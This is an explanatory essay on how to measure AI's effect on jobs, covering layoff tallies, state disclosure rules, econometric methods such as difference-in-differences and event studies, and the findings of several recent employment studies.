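Most public discussion relies on the reasons employers give instead of reconstructing their motives. The best-known tally comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the cuts they announced in November 2026, or 28% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Employers had by then attributed 142,393 cuts to AI that year, compared with 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025. The total since 2023 was 214,218.

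CME Group (2026) says the tally uses mass-layoff data from state labour departments, and advises reading it with caution. It counts announced cuts, most of which employers have yet to make, and includes multinational firms' overseas jobs (Recruiting News Network, *Layoff announcements just hit the highest level since the pandemic*). In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, and gave AI as one reason (Human Resources Director). Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. This four-year plan may therefore account for much of the November jump.

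The tally also appears to give each cut a single reason, so cuts at a firm that reorganises around AI during a downturn could be counted under AI, restructuring or economic conditions. Blumenfeld's report for November 2025 lists 20,217 cuts under restructuring and 6,280 under AI. Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while total announced cuts fell by 41%. Employers may have relabelled cuts they would have made anyway, or AI may have added cuts while other causes eased. Blumenfeld reports that government cuts alone fell by 92%.

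### What employers tell the state

New York's WARN Act requires businesses with 50 or more employees to notify the state before large layoffs. Since March 2025 the notice form has included a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology. In a little over a year more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The companies include Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

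If automation had contributed to layoffs at one in twenty of these companies, and each had answered accurately and independently of the others, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box would be about 1 in 3,700. So either automation contributed at fewer companies than that, or some did not report it. The Challenger figures don't show which explanation is right, because they cover the whole country and count jobs rather than companies, so a few large employers can produce most of the total.

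The form is ambiguous enough for employers to leave the box empty. National Law Review points out that the legislature never amended the statute to match the new question, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether it must be the only cause of a layoff or just one of several. Even when the answer is clear, employers have a reason not to give it. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that makes layoff-management software, spoke of "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, in an interview reprinted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

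### Reasons to credit AI

Firms often have the opposite incentive when they speak to investors. Critics call it "AI washing" when a firm credits AI with cuts it made for other reasons. Brookings argues that executives under constant pressure to show results from AI have an incentive to overstate its role in their decisions, and that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to having hired too many people. A firm could credit AI on an earnings call and leave New York's box unchecked for the same layoff. Comparing the two statements would show how much the answer depends on the audience, but not which answer was true.

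Surveys of executives give some support to the suspicion of AI washing. About 90% of executives in an Atlanta Federal Reserve study said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies, according to Mark Ma's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Fortune, 2026). If AI is not yet saving labour at most firms, it is unlikely to have replaced many of their workers. But the firms that cut jobs may be among the other 10%, or may have acted on what they expected AI to do.

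Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. When announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts attributed to AI. Ma thinks this is probably not a coincidence and that managers cut staff to show a return on their AI spending. However, an AI boom or a fashion for mentioning AI could have raised both, even if neither affected the other. The study also weakens one argument for AI washing, because share prices barely moved on average after these layoff announcements. The jump in Block's shares was therefore not typical, though executives may still hope for a similar one.

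Ma also found that some companies dismissed people before investing in AI, to free up money for it. Judging by the dates alone, the dismissals would seem to be part of a plan unrelated to AI, but these companies might have kept their staff without the prospect of AI.

### Cuts that firms reverse

Job cuts based on expectations about AI can also be mistakes. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank workers' union said that calls were increasing, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted an error. Belief in the bot led to the decision but had no lasting effect on those 45 jobs. A tally of announced cuts would include them but miss the reversal, so a study should measure employment at several later dates.

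### New disclosure rules

Two states now ask employers about AI in their layoff notices, and a third will soon do so, but each uses different wording. New York asks whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required notices to state whether layoffs are "related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. California's law takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. It applies when AI or other automation causes layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs.

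If a firm planned to cut 10% of its staff but cut 11% because of AI, it should probably report the layoffs as related to AI in Connecticut, while in California it could argue that AI's role was not substantial. Each state would then treat all the layoffs alike, although AI caused one in eleven of them. A firm that dismisses people because it expects AI to do their work next year might not have to mention AI in Connecticut, since it does not use the system yet.

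Researchers will be able to check California's notices, at least in part, because employers must list the job functions they will automate. The state must also publish quarterly summaries. But the notices cover only layoffs, relocations and closures. An earlier version of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would also have required employers to report when they stopped hiring because of AI, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

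In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports would cover firms that did not lay anyone off, which layoff notices leave out and which any comparison needs. In late August, supporters were still urging the governor to sign the bill. A bill in Congress would have the Department of Labor collect reports of AI-related layoffs from companies and federal agencies, according to Giella.

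## Comparing adopters before and after: event studies and difference-in-differences

Once researchers know who adopted AI and when, they usually compare how adopters and non-adopters changed. *Difference-in-differences* is the change among adopters minus the change among a comparison group. The practitioner's guide *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

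The calculation needs only four numbers. Suppose one group of firms adopts AI in 2025 and another does not. The figures are invented and give the average number of staff per firm.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 500 | 480 | −20 |
| Non-adopters | 200 | 196 | −4 |

difference-in-differences = (480 − 500) − (196 − 200) = −16 jobs per firm.

The adopters' larger size does not bias the estimate, because the method compares each group with its own past. The estimate is correct if adopters would also have lost 4 jobs each without AI. The assumption that adopters would have changed as the comparison group did, had they not adopted AI, is called *parallel trends*. In the example of the thousand firms, the outcome was already a change in staff, so the raw gap of −5.4 points was a difference-in-differences. The selection bias of −4.4 points was the amount by which parallel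 trends failed.

The estimated effect depends on whether job losses are measured in percentages or headcounts. Adopters shrank by 4% and non-adopters by 2%. If adopters would have shrunk by the same *percentage* as non-adopters without AI, they would have lost 10 jobs each, so AI eliminated 10 jobs per adopter rather than the 16 estimated from headcounts. Parallel trends can hold for percentages and fail for headcounts, or the reverse. Percentages are usually the safer choice because adopters tend to be much larger than non-adopters, but a researcher should choose before seeing both results.

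How a study weights its observations can matter as much. Baker and colleagues compare death rates in American counties whose states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in 2014 with rates in counties whose states did not. When every county counts equally, expansion appears to add 0.1 deaths per 100,000 adults. When counties are weighted by population, it appears to prevent 2.6. Likewise, a study of AI that counts every firm equally estimates the effect on the average firm, while one that weights firms by number of staff estimates the effect on the average worker's employer.

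### From four numbers to an event study

An *event study* makes the same comparison separately for each period before and after adoption. It assumes that AI had no effect before the event date the researcher chooses, an assumption economists call "no anticipation". If a firm expects an AI system next year and therefore stops replacing people who leave, its staff has already fallen by the time the system arrives, and the estimate will miss that part of the effect. Researchers can address this by dating the event from the announcement, or from the first internal discussion if the records show it.

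Researchers must also choose a comparison group. Firms that never adopt AI may be unusual, especially now that so many firms have it. Firms that adopt later are probably more like the adopters, but they may already be changing in preparation. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) explains that a comparison with firms that never adopt requires parallel trends only after adoption, while using any firm that has not yet adopted requires them in the years before as well.

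A short window after adoption misses effects that build up slowly, but a longer one requires parallel trends to hold in every year it covers. An estimate for the fifth year after adoption therefore rests on a stronger assumption than an estimate for the first.

The regression is

Sᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + Σ βₖ Dᵢₜ(k) + eᵢₜ, summing over every k except −1.

Here Sᵢₜ is the staff of firm i in year t, aᵢ is the firm's usual level, bₜ is whatever happened to all firms that year, and eᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Dᵢₜ(k) equals 1 if firm i is an adopter and year t falls k years after its adoption, and 0 otherwise. The regression leaves out k = −1, the year before adoption, and measures every other year against it.

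If β₂ is −5, adopters lost five more jobs than the comparison group between the year before adoption and two years after it. If β₋₃ is +2, adopters had two more jobs relative to the comparison group three years before adoption than one year before, so their relative employment was already falling. Under parallel trends and no anticipation, the coefficients after adoption estimate the effect on adopters. The coefficients before adoption are a *placebo test*, an analysis of a period when AI should have had no effect. Researchers usually plot all the coefficients on one graph and look for a line that is flat before adoption and breaks afterward.

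### When one board meeting approves both

For motivated adopters, that graph can look perfect and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI. At 50 of them, the board approves the purchase and, at the same meeting, a 10% staff cut that it would have made without AI. AI causes all 100 firms to cut one more percentage point. Staff numbers were steady at every firm before adoption and stay steady at the comparison firms afterward.

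| Years since adoption | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' staff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| Comparison firms' staff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Event-study estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| True effect of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Five of the six points would have happened anyway. The flat line before adoption rules out a slow drift, such as a retailer closing shops year after year, but not a decision made on the day of adoption. Ten more years of earlier data wouldn't help, because they would only show more zeros. This is why the June 2026 version of Rice and Guerrini's study still warns about unobserved restructuring plans, even though chance could easily explain the small differences between adopters and their matched firms before adoption.

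The researcher needs evidence from outside the graph. Board papers may show what the directors would have done without the software. The researcher can also look at jobs that the software cannot do. If a firm buys a system that answers customers' calls and then cuts its warehouse staff by the same proportion as its call staff, a general plan to cut costs is the more likely explanation. This check can mislead, though, because some firms dismiss people to pay for AI.

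Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) prove in *Selection and parallel trends* that if firms may adopt for any reason, including what they foresee about their own future, parallel trends is guaranteed only if every firm's staff would have changed by the same amount without AI. Data on non-adopters will normally be enough to reject this, since some grow while others shrink. So anyone who uses the method has to argue that firms adopted for a narrower set of reasons. Parallel trends would hold, for example, if firms adopted because of lasting traits such as their sector, and those traits had no bearing on how fast they would grow. The board in the example is about the worst case for the method, because it knows what will happen to its staff without AI, having just decided it.

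### Adopting after a bad year

Some adopters act because things have recently gone wrong. The economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people's earnings tended to fall shortly before they entered job-training programmes, and economists now call a fall like this before any programme *Ashenfelter's dip*.

A call centre that normally resolves 100 cases per worker each week might fall to 90 through bad luck. Its managers buy a chatbot, and the figure returns to 100, as it would have done without the chatbot. Comparable centres stay at 100 throughout. The difference-in-differences estimate of the chatbot's effect is 10 extra cases per worker each week, though the true effect is zero. Similarly, a police force that buys cameras after an exceptional wave of protests will probably see fewer protests the next year, even if the cameras have no effect.

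The bias depends on whether the bad year was temporary. Ghanem and colleagues show that when adopters respond to their recent results, parallel trends requires shocks to last, so that this year's level is the best forecast of next year's, apart from changes common to everyone. If the call centre would have stayed at 90, that is the right baseline, but if it would have recovered, the researcher should measure from an earlier year. Measuring from two years before adoption gives the correct answer of zero when the slump was temporary, but when it was permanent, a useless chatbot appears to have caused a drop of 10 cases a week. The researcher can't tell from the graph alone which baseline to use, because temporary and permanent slumps look identical up to adoption.

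These errors can be large in practice. Ghanem and colleagues re-examined National Supported Work, an American training scheme for which a randomised experiment provides a benchmark. Difference-in-differences without controls for participants' characteristics missed the experimental result by a large and statistically significant margin. Adding controls reduced the error.

### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

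The usual test for parallel trends can miss a slow drift between adopters and the comparison group. Suppose that, without AI, adopters would have lost one percentage point of staff a year relative to the comparison group, and that the study estimates this drift before adoption with a standard error of one point. The test rejects parallel trends only when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so it would detect this drift 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the researcher would report that trends were parallel, and by the third year the drift would have added three points to AI's apparent effect.

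In the Medicaid study, the estimates from before the expansion average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, and that average is larger than all but one of the estimates from after it. Many researchers would still treat the study as passing the pre-trends test, because none of the earlier estimates differs significantly from zero. Baker and colleagues warn against judging event-study graphs by eye.

Publishing only the studies that pass a test for trends before adoption can increase the bias, as Jonathan Roth argued in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022). If adopters' staff numbers were already drifting down, a study is more likely to pass when those numbers happen to be unusually high in the last year before adoption, because this hides the drift. But the study measures every later year against that one, so the later fall looks bigger too.

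### Bounding the departure from parallel trends

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023), by Ashesh Rambachan and Roth, proposes a better use of the years before adoption. The researcher sets a limit on how far from parallel the trends might have been after adoption, instead of asking whether they were exactly parallel, and reports every effect consistent with that limit. The limit can come from outside knowledge or be a multiple of the largest departure seen between two consecutive periods before adoption.

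Suppose the largest such departure is one percentage point. The middle column below allows departures up to that size in each year after adoption, and the right-hand column allows departures up to twice that size. The figures are invented and leave out sampling error.

| Year | Estimated effect on staff | Up to 1 point a year | Up to 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of adoption | −3 | −4 to −2 | −5 to −1 |
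| One year later | −4 | −6 to −2 | −8 to 0 |
| Two years later | −4 | −7 to −1 | −10 to +2 |

The range widens with time because departures can accumulate. If departures are at most one point a year, we can still conclude that AI reduced staff in all three years, but if they could be as large as two points a year, we can conclude this only for the year of adoption.

Real data often give a much less informative range. In the Medicaid study, the first-year estimate is −2.6 and the largest earlier departure is about 4, so the range is −6.6 to +1.4. When Baker and colleagues also allow for sampling error, the range widens to −11.1 to +5.1, which includes implausibly large effects in both directions.

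The method also depends on the earlier years being informative. For the 100 firms whose boards approved the AI and the cuts together, the largest departure before adoption is zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so both bounds equal the wrong answer of −6. To include the true effect of −1, the researcher would have to allow a departure of at least five points after adoption. Only outside knowledge, such as how deeply firms cut when they restructure without AI, could justify that limit.

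### Firms that adopt in different years

Firms adopt AI at different times, and this causes trouble even when parallel trends holds. Take two equal groups of firms that would have kept 100 employees each without AI, and suppose the effect of AI grows with time.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (adopt in year 2) | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Late adopters (adopt in year 3) | 100 | 100 | 98 |

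For years the standard approach was a "two-way fixed effects" regression, which has a term for each firm, a term for each year and a single yes-or-no variable for whether the firm has adopted yet. Here it averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, early adopters lose 2 jobs and late adopters lose none, which gives the correct effect of −2. Between years 2 and 3, late adopters lose 2 jobs while early adopters, now the comparison group, lose 8, which gives −2 − (−8) = +6. The average is +2, which wrongly implies that AI creates jobs when it destroyed jobs at every firm that used it.

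The mistake is to treat the early adopters' continuing losses as what would have happened to late adopters without AI. Written in terms of the true effects, the regression's answer is

(−2) − ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−2) = +2.

The regression gives a negative weight to the early adopters' second year with AI, when AI did the most damage. Adding an equal-sized group of firms that never adopt and stay at 100 raises that weight to zero. The estimate is then −2, which is closer to the truth, but the true average effect over the three group-years with AI is about −4.7.

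Several newer methods avoid this by excluding firms that have already adopted AI from the comparison group. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's 2021 method groups firms by the year they adopted and calculates a separate difference-in-differences for each group in each later year, comparing it only with firms that never adopt or have not adopted yet. With the never-adopters included, the three results are −2, −10 and −2, which average to the correct −4.7. Another method, imputation, fits the firm and year terms using only data from non-adopters and from adopters before they adopted. It then predicts each adopter's staff without AI and subtracts the prediction from the actual figure.

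Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham address the same problem for event studies in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018). They estimate the path of effects separately for each group of firms that adopted in the same year, then average the paths by time since adoption. In the example, this gives −2 for the year of adoption and −10 for the year after. The ordinary event-study regression can mix effects from different years, and *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) points out that its coefficients before adoption can therefore differ from zero even when trends are parallel. This means a study can wrongly fail a pre-trend test as well as wrongly pass one.

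Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how often the problem changes a published result by using AI agents to replicate 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and re-estimating them with newer methods. The sign flipped in 14.9% of comparisons with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's and in 12.0% of those with imputation. Many of these flips were noise. Only 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons, respectively, had both a flipped sign and a statistically significant difference between the estimates. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors on average 40% larger for the first and 9% larger for imputation.

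So the old regression is usually less misleading than the worst-case arithmetic suggests. Research on AI may be more vulnerable than most, because the bias is worst when effects grow over time, and firms tend to use AI more heavily in the years after they adopt it. In the June version of Rice and Guerrini's study, the estimated effect on yearly employment growth is −1.4 percentage points with the old regression and −0.95 with Sun and Abraham's method, which is about a third smaller.

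The newer methods choose better comparisons and average them sensibly, but they still assume that adopters would have followed the same trend as the comparison group without AI. They therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that adopters already planned to make.

### Matching and synthetic control

Other methods try to make that assumption more believable by building a comparison group that resembles the adopters. *Matching* pairs each adopter with a non-adopter that has similar recorded characteristics. Researchers then check how similar the groups are, usually by dividing the gap in each characteristic by its standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a result above 0.25 is worrying. Rice and Guerrini reduced the largest of 15 such gaps from 0.51 to 0.09. The characteristics should date from before adoption so that none is a mediator.

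When there is only one adopter, or a handful, no single non-adopter may be similar enough to serve as a comparison. *Synthetic control* instead compares the adopter with a weighted average of several non-adopters. Suppose a city buys facial recognition after three years in which its police detained 60, 70 and 80 protesters. One city without the software detained 40, 50 and 70, and another detained 80, 90 and 90. Neither city matches the first, but their average is 60, 70 and 80. In the following year, the two cities without the software detain 80 and 100 protesters, an average of 90. If the city with the software detains 120, the estimated effect is 30 more protesters detained. To judge whether 30 is unusual, the researcher can pretend that each city without the software bought it that year and repeat the calculation. With only two such cities, this check would mean little, so real applications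 need many more.

*Generalized synthetic control* extends the idea to many adopters with a model of the forces that act on everyone. The model writes a firm's outcome without AI as

outcome = (the firm's sensitivity to each common force × the strength of that force) + noise,

along with any measured characteristics. The researcher estimates the common forces from non-adopters and each adopter's sensitivity from its own years before adoption, then predicts what would have happened next. This can deal with a shock that hits adopters harder. If technology firms have always cut three jobs for every one that other firms cut when interest rates rise, the model will expect them to do so again.

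A forecast based on past data cannot account for a change of plan that coincides with adoption. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) represents a policy's effect as a change in the treated units' sensitivities to common factors after the policy starts. A new chief executive who buys AI and also reacts more sharply to every downturn would produce the same change even if the AI had no effect. Likewise, if the interior ministry ordered a crackdown in the month the city bought its cameras, and the police would have detained 115 people without them, the cameras added 5 detentions rather than 30. A close match on past data cannot reveal this, because the order did not affect that data.

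### Using ChatGPT's launch instead of each firm's own date

Because adopters choose when to adopt AI, one alternative is to use a date they didn't choose, such as the release of ChatGPT, which no firm could have timed to coincide with its layoffs. Researchers can compare jobs or firms with high and low AI exposure before and after the release.

ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so no group went without it. *Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) analyzes comparisons of this kind, in which an event reaches every unit and the groups differ only in some earlier trait. Under the usual assumptions, such a comparison measures how much *more* the event affected one group than the other, not its total effect. If ChatGPT reduced employment by 3% in highly exposed jobs and by 1% in the rest, the estimate is −2 points. The estimate is also −2 points if ChatGPT reduced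 employment by 1% in exposed jobs and raised it by 1% elsewhere, though total employment may not have fallen.

The comparison also does not show that exposure caused the difference. Xu and colleagues re-examine a study of China's famine of 1958 to 1961, in which deaths rose less in counties with more social capital, measured by the number of family genealogy books. To conclude that social capital saved lives, a researcher has to rule out other factors, such as income or the quality of local government, that were correlated with social capital and also affected the change in deaths. The same problem arises with exposed jobs, which differ from other jobs in more than their exposure to AI.

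When a study uses each firm's own adoption date, the main risk is a plan that the firm made at the same time. When it uses a single public date, the main risk is a common shock that happened to hit exposed jobs harder, as rising interest rates may have done in late 2022. Spreading adoption dates over several years gives some protection against common shocks, but none against plans that firms made when they adopted.

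Firms still choose whether to adopt AI when a study uses an event whose timing they didn't control. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) calls ChatGPT's release an exogenous shock, meaning one from outside the banks, and estimates that American banks that adopted generative AI lost 4.28 percentage points of return on equity. But it identifies adopters from what banks wrote about generative AI in their regulatory filings. A bank already planning an expensive overhaul may have been more likely both to adopt AI and to earn less.

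To avoid this, the researcher has to define the groups by something fixed before the launch, such as the share of a bank's staff who answered customer queries in 2021. The estimate then covers every bank with many such staff, including those that never bought AI, so it is not yet the effect on adopters.

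## Employment: what studies of exposed jobs and adopting firms show

Economists have compared exposed jobs with less exposed ones, and AI adopters with non-adopters, with conflicting results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that young Americans in exposed jobs have fallen far behind their peers. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that adopting firms employ fewer junior staff, while *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that the heaviest adopters employ more. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark.

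| Study | Data | Comparison | Estimate | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | Exposed and less exposed jobs, ages 22 to 25 | 19% fewer workers | Exposed jobs differ in other ways |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US online CVs and job postings, 2015 to 2025 | Firms that advertise for AI specialists and firms that do not | 9% fewer junior staff | Adopters may have frozen hiring for other reasons |
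| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments by 21,559 US firms, plus online CVs | Heavy AI spenders and firms that become heavy spenders later | 10% more staff | Firms may buy AI when they are about to grow |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and official registers to December 2024 | Chatbot users and non-users, and their workplaces | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% | Many workers use chatbots unprompted |

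### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers in June 2026 than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in November 2022).

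Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. This is a partial placebo test, because a slump in demand for software, for example, should also hurt experienced programmers. But a firm that runs short of money often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which mainly hurts people who don't have a job yet. The gap did come from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did young workers elsewhere.

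A general hiring slowdown could produce such a gap without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in those jobs depends more on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility and answer that a similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21.

They also tested other explanations by controlling for features of each occupation. The figures below compare employment growth in the most and least exposed groups, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

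| Control | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes it, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly. The interest-rate check is weaker than it looks, because its measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects their effect on industries that produce goods, while exposed jobs are mostly office work. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings instead of payrolls, found that accounting for remote work considerably weakens the link between AI exposure and employment.

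Controlling for education halves the gap. With all three controls, the margin of error runs from about −19 points to +3, so the data are consistent with no gap and with one as large as the original. The education control uses the share of graduates in each occupation in 2017, which generative AI cannot have changed, so it is not a mediator. Whether to include it depends on what that share measures. If something unrelated to AI hurt graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling, the share is a confounder and −9 points is the better estimate. But because AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, the share may be another measure of exposure, in which case controlling for it would remove part of AI's effect.

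Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range, which is hard to narrow because exposure and education are closely correlated. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% graduates. But among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment is the kind of job in which it fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used logs of conversations with Claude to separate jobs in which people hand whole tasks to the AI from jobs in which they use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell more in jobs where people hand over more tasks, by about 10% for each standard deviation, but did not fall where people use AI as an aid. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. Outsourcing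 might, since a task that is easy to hand to a chatbot may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad.

### A decline that started before ChatGPT

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was already falling relative to the least exposed jobs when ChatGPT came out. It rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the first 13 points of the fall undid the pandemic boom, which had disappeared by November 2022. A return to normal would not explain the remaining 17 points, which took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

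The speed of the fall is weaker evidence for an AI effect. The decline averaged a little over 5 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022 (13 points in total) and a little under 5 points a year from then to June 2026 (17 points), so it was no faster on average after ChatGPT's release than before. Extending the earlier decline in a straight line would have predicted roughly the current gap. Attributing the last 17 points to AI requires assuming that the earlier decline would have ended by itself at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

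Other researchers also date the trouble to before ChatGPT, including Frank and colleagues in their 2026 paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for exposed jobs began to fall in 2022, before the release. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT.

Even if the decline began early, AI may have contributed to it since. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. By then AI tools were much better and more firms used them. But in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest revision, the same economists warn that estimates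 accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. They present their findings as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial firms. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed jobs than the economy as a whole, and some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside it. The 19%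 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap nationwide.

Studies of workers of all ages disagree too. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant change in American job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations. This finding and a fall in young workers' employment could both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total, and a fall that comes from reduced hiring doesn't show up in layoffs.

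Two studies by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, one of them with Daniel Carey, found declines. Job postings fell by 6.1% on average across 39 countries in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, according to the university's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Total employment fell by 4.5% at British firms whose staff do highly exposed work, according to the university's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). The British study groups firms by the work their staff do, so firms' reasons for buying AI don't bias its results, but other differences between exposed firms and the rest could.

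### Firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger study adoption itself. They searched almost 200 million American job postings for "integrator" jobs, in which people are hired to build generative AI into a firm's work, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised one. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up under 4% of the firms in the sample but about 16% of the jobs. To count junior and senior staff, they used online CVs collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company.

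Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. In the six quarters from the start of 2023, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. When they measured from each firm's first advertisement instead, they found no significant difference in the eight quarters before it and an 8% fall in junior employment eight quarters after it.

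They also compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that shrinks both groups alike. The fall was again about 9%. This comparison rules out a plan to cut all staff by a tenth as the cause, but not an ordinary hiring freeze. For example, a firm with 100 junior and 100 senior employees might each year lose 10 of each, promote another 10 juniors, and hire 20 juniors to fill the gaps. If it hires nobody for a year, it ends up with 80 juniors and 100 seniors. Even without any effect from AI, junior employment has fallen by 20% relative to senior employment.

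The real decline resembles a general hiring freeze in one respect, since it came mainly from reduced hiring while junior departures also fell. Other findings count against a general freeze. Junior employment at adopters fell about 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, and tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs. A freeze aimed at software and office staff could explain the first finding, but it would not so easily explain why firms changed the content of the junior jobs they still advertised. Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether junior employment at adopters reacts more strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates, and found no evidence that it does.

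The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, though their data cannot test this directly. If non-adopters had the same expectation and also hired less, comparing adopters with non-adopters understates its effect. If firms overestimated what AI could soon do, some of the lost jobs may come back.

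### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian and colleagues identify adopters from payments handled by Ramp, which processes firms' card spending and bills. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp and the other works for Revelio Labs. They count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. "High-intensity" adopters are the top third by AI spending per employee in those months. They spent an average of $34 per employee a month, compared with $3 for the rest. The study compares each of them with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would, at a similar intensity.

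Over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders averaged 10.2% more staff than this comparison would predict, and 12% more entry-level staff. The other adopters showed no significant change. When Kharazian and colleagues divided the firms by sector, the increase was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

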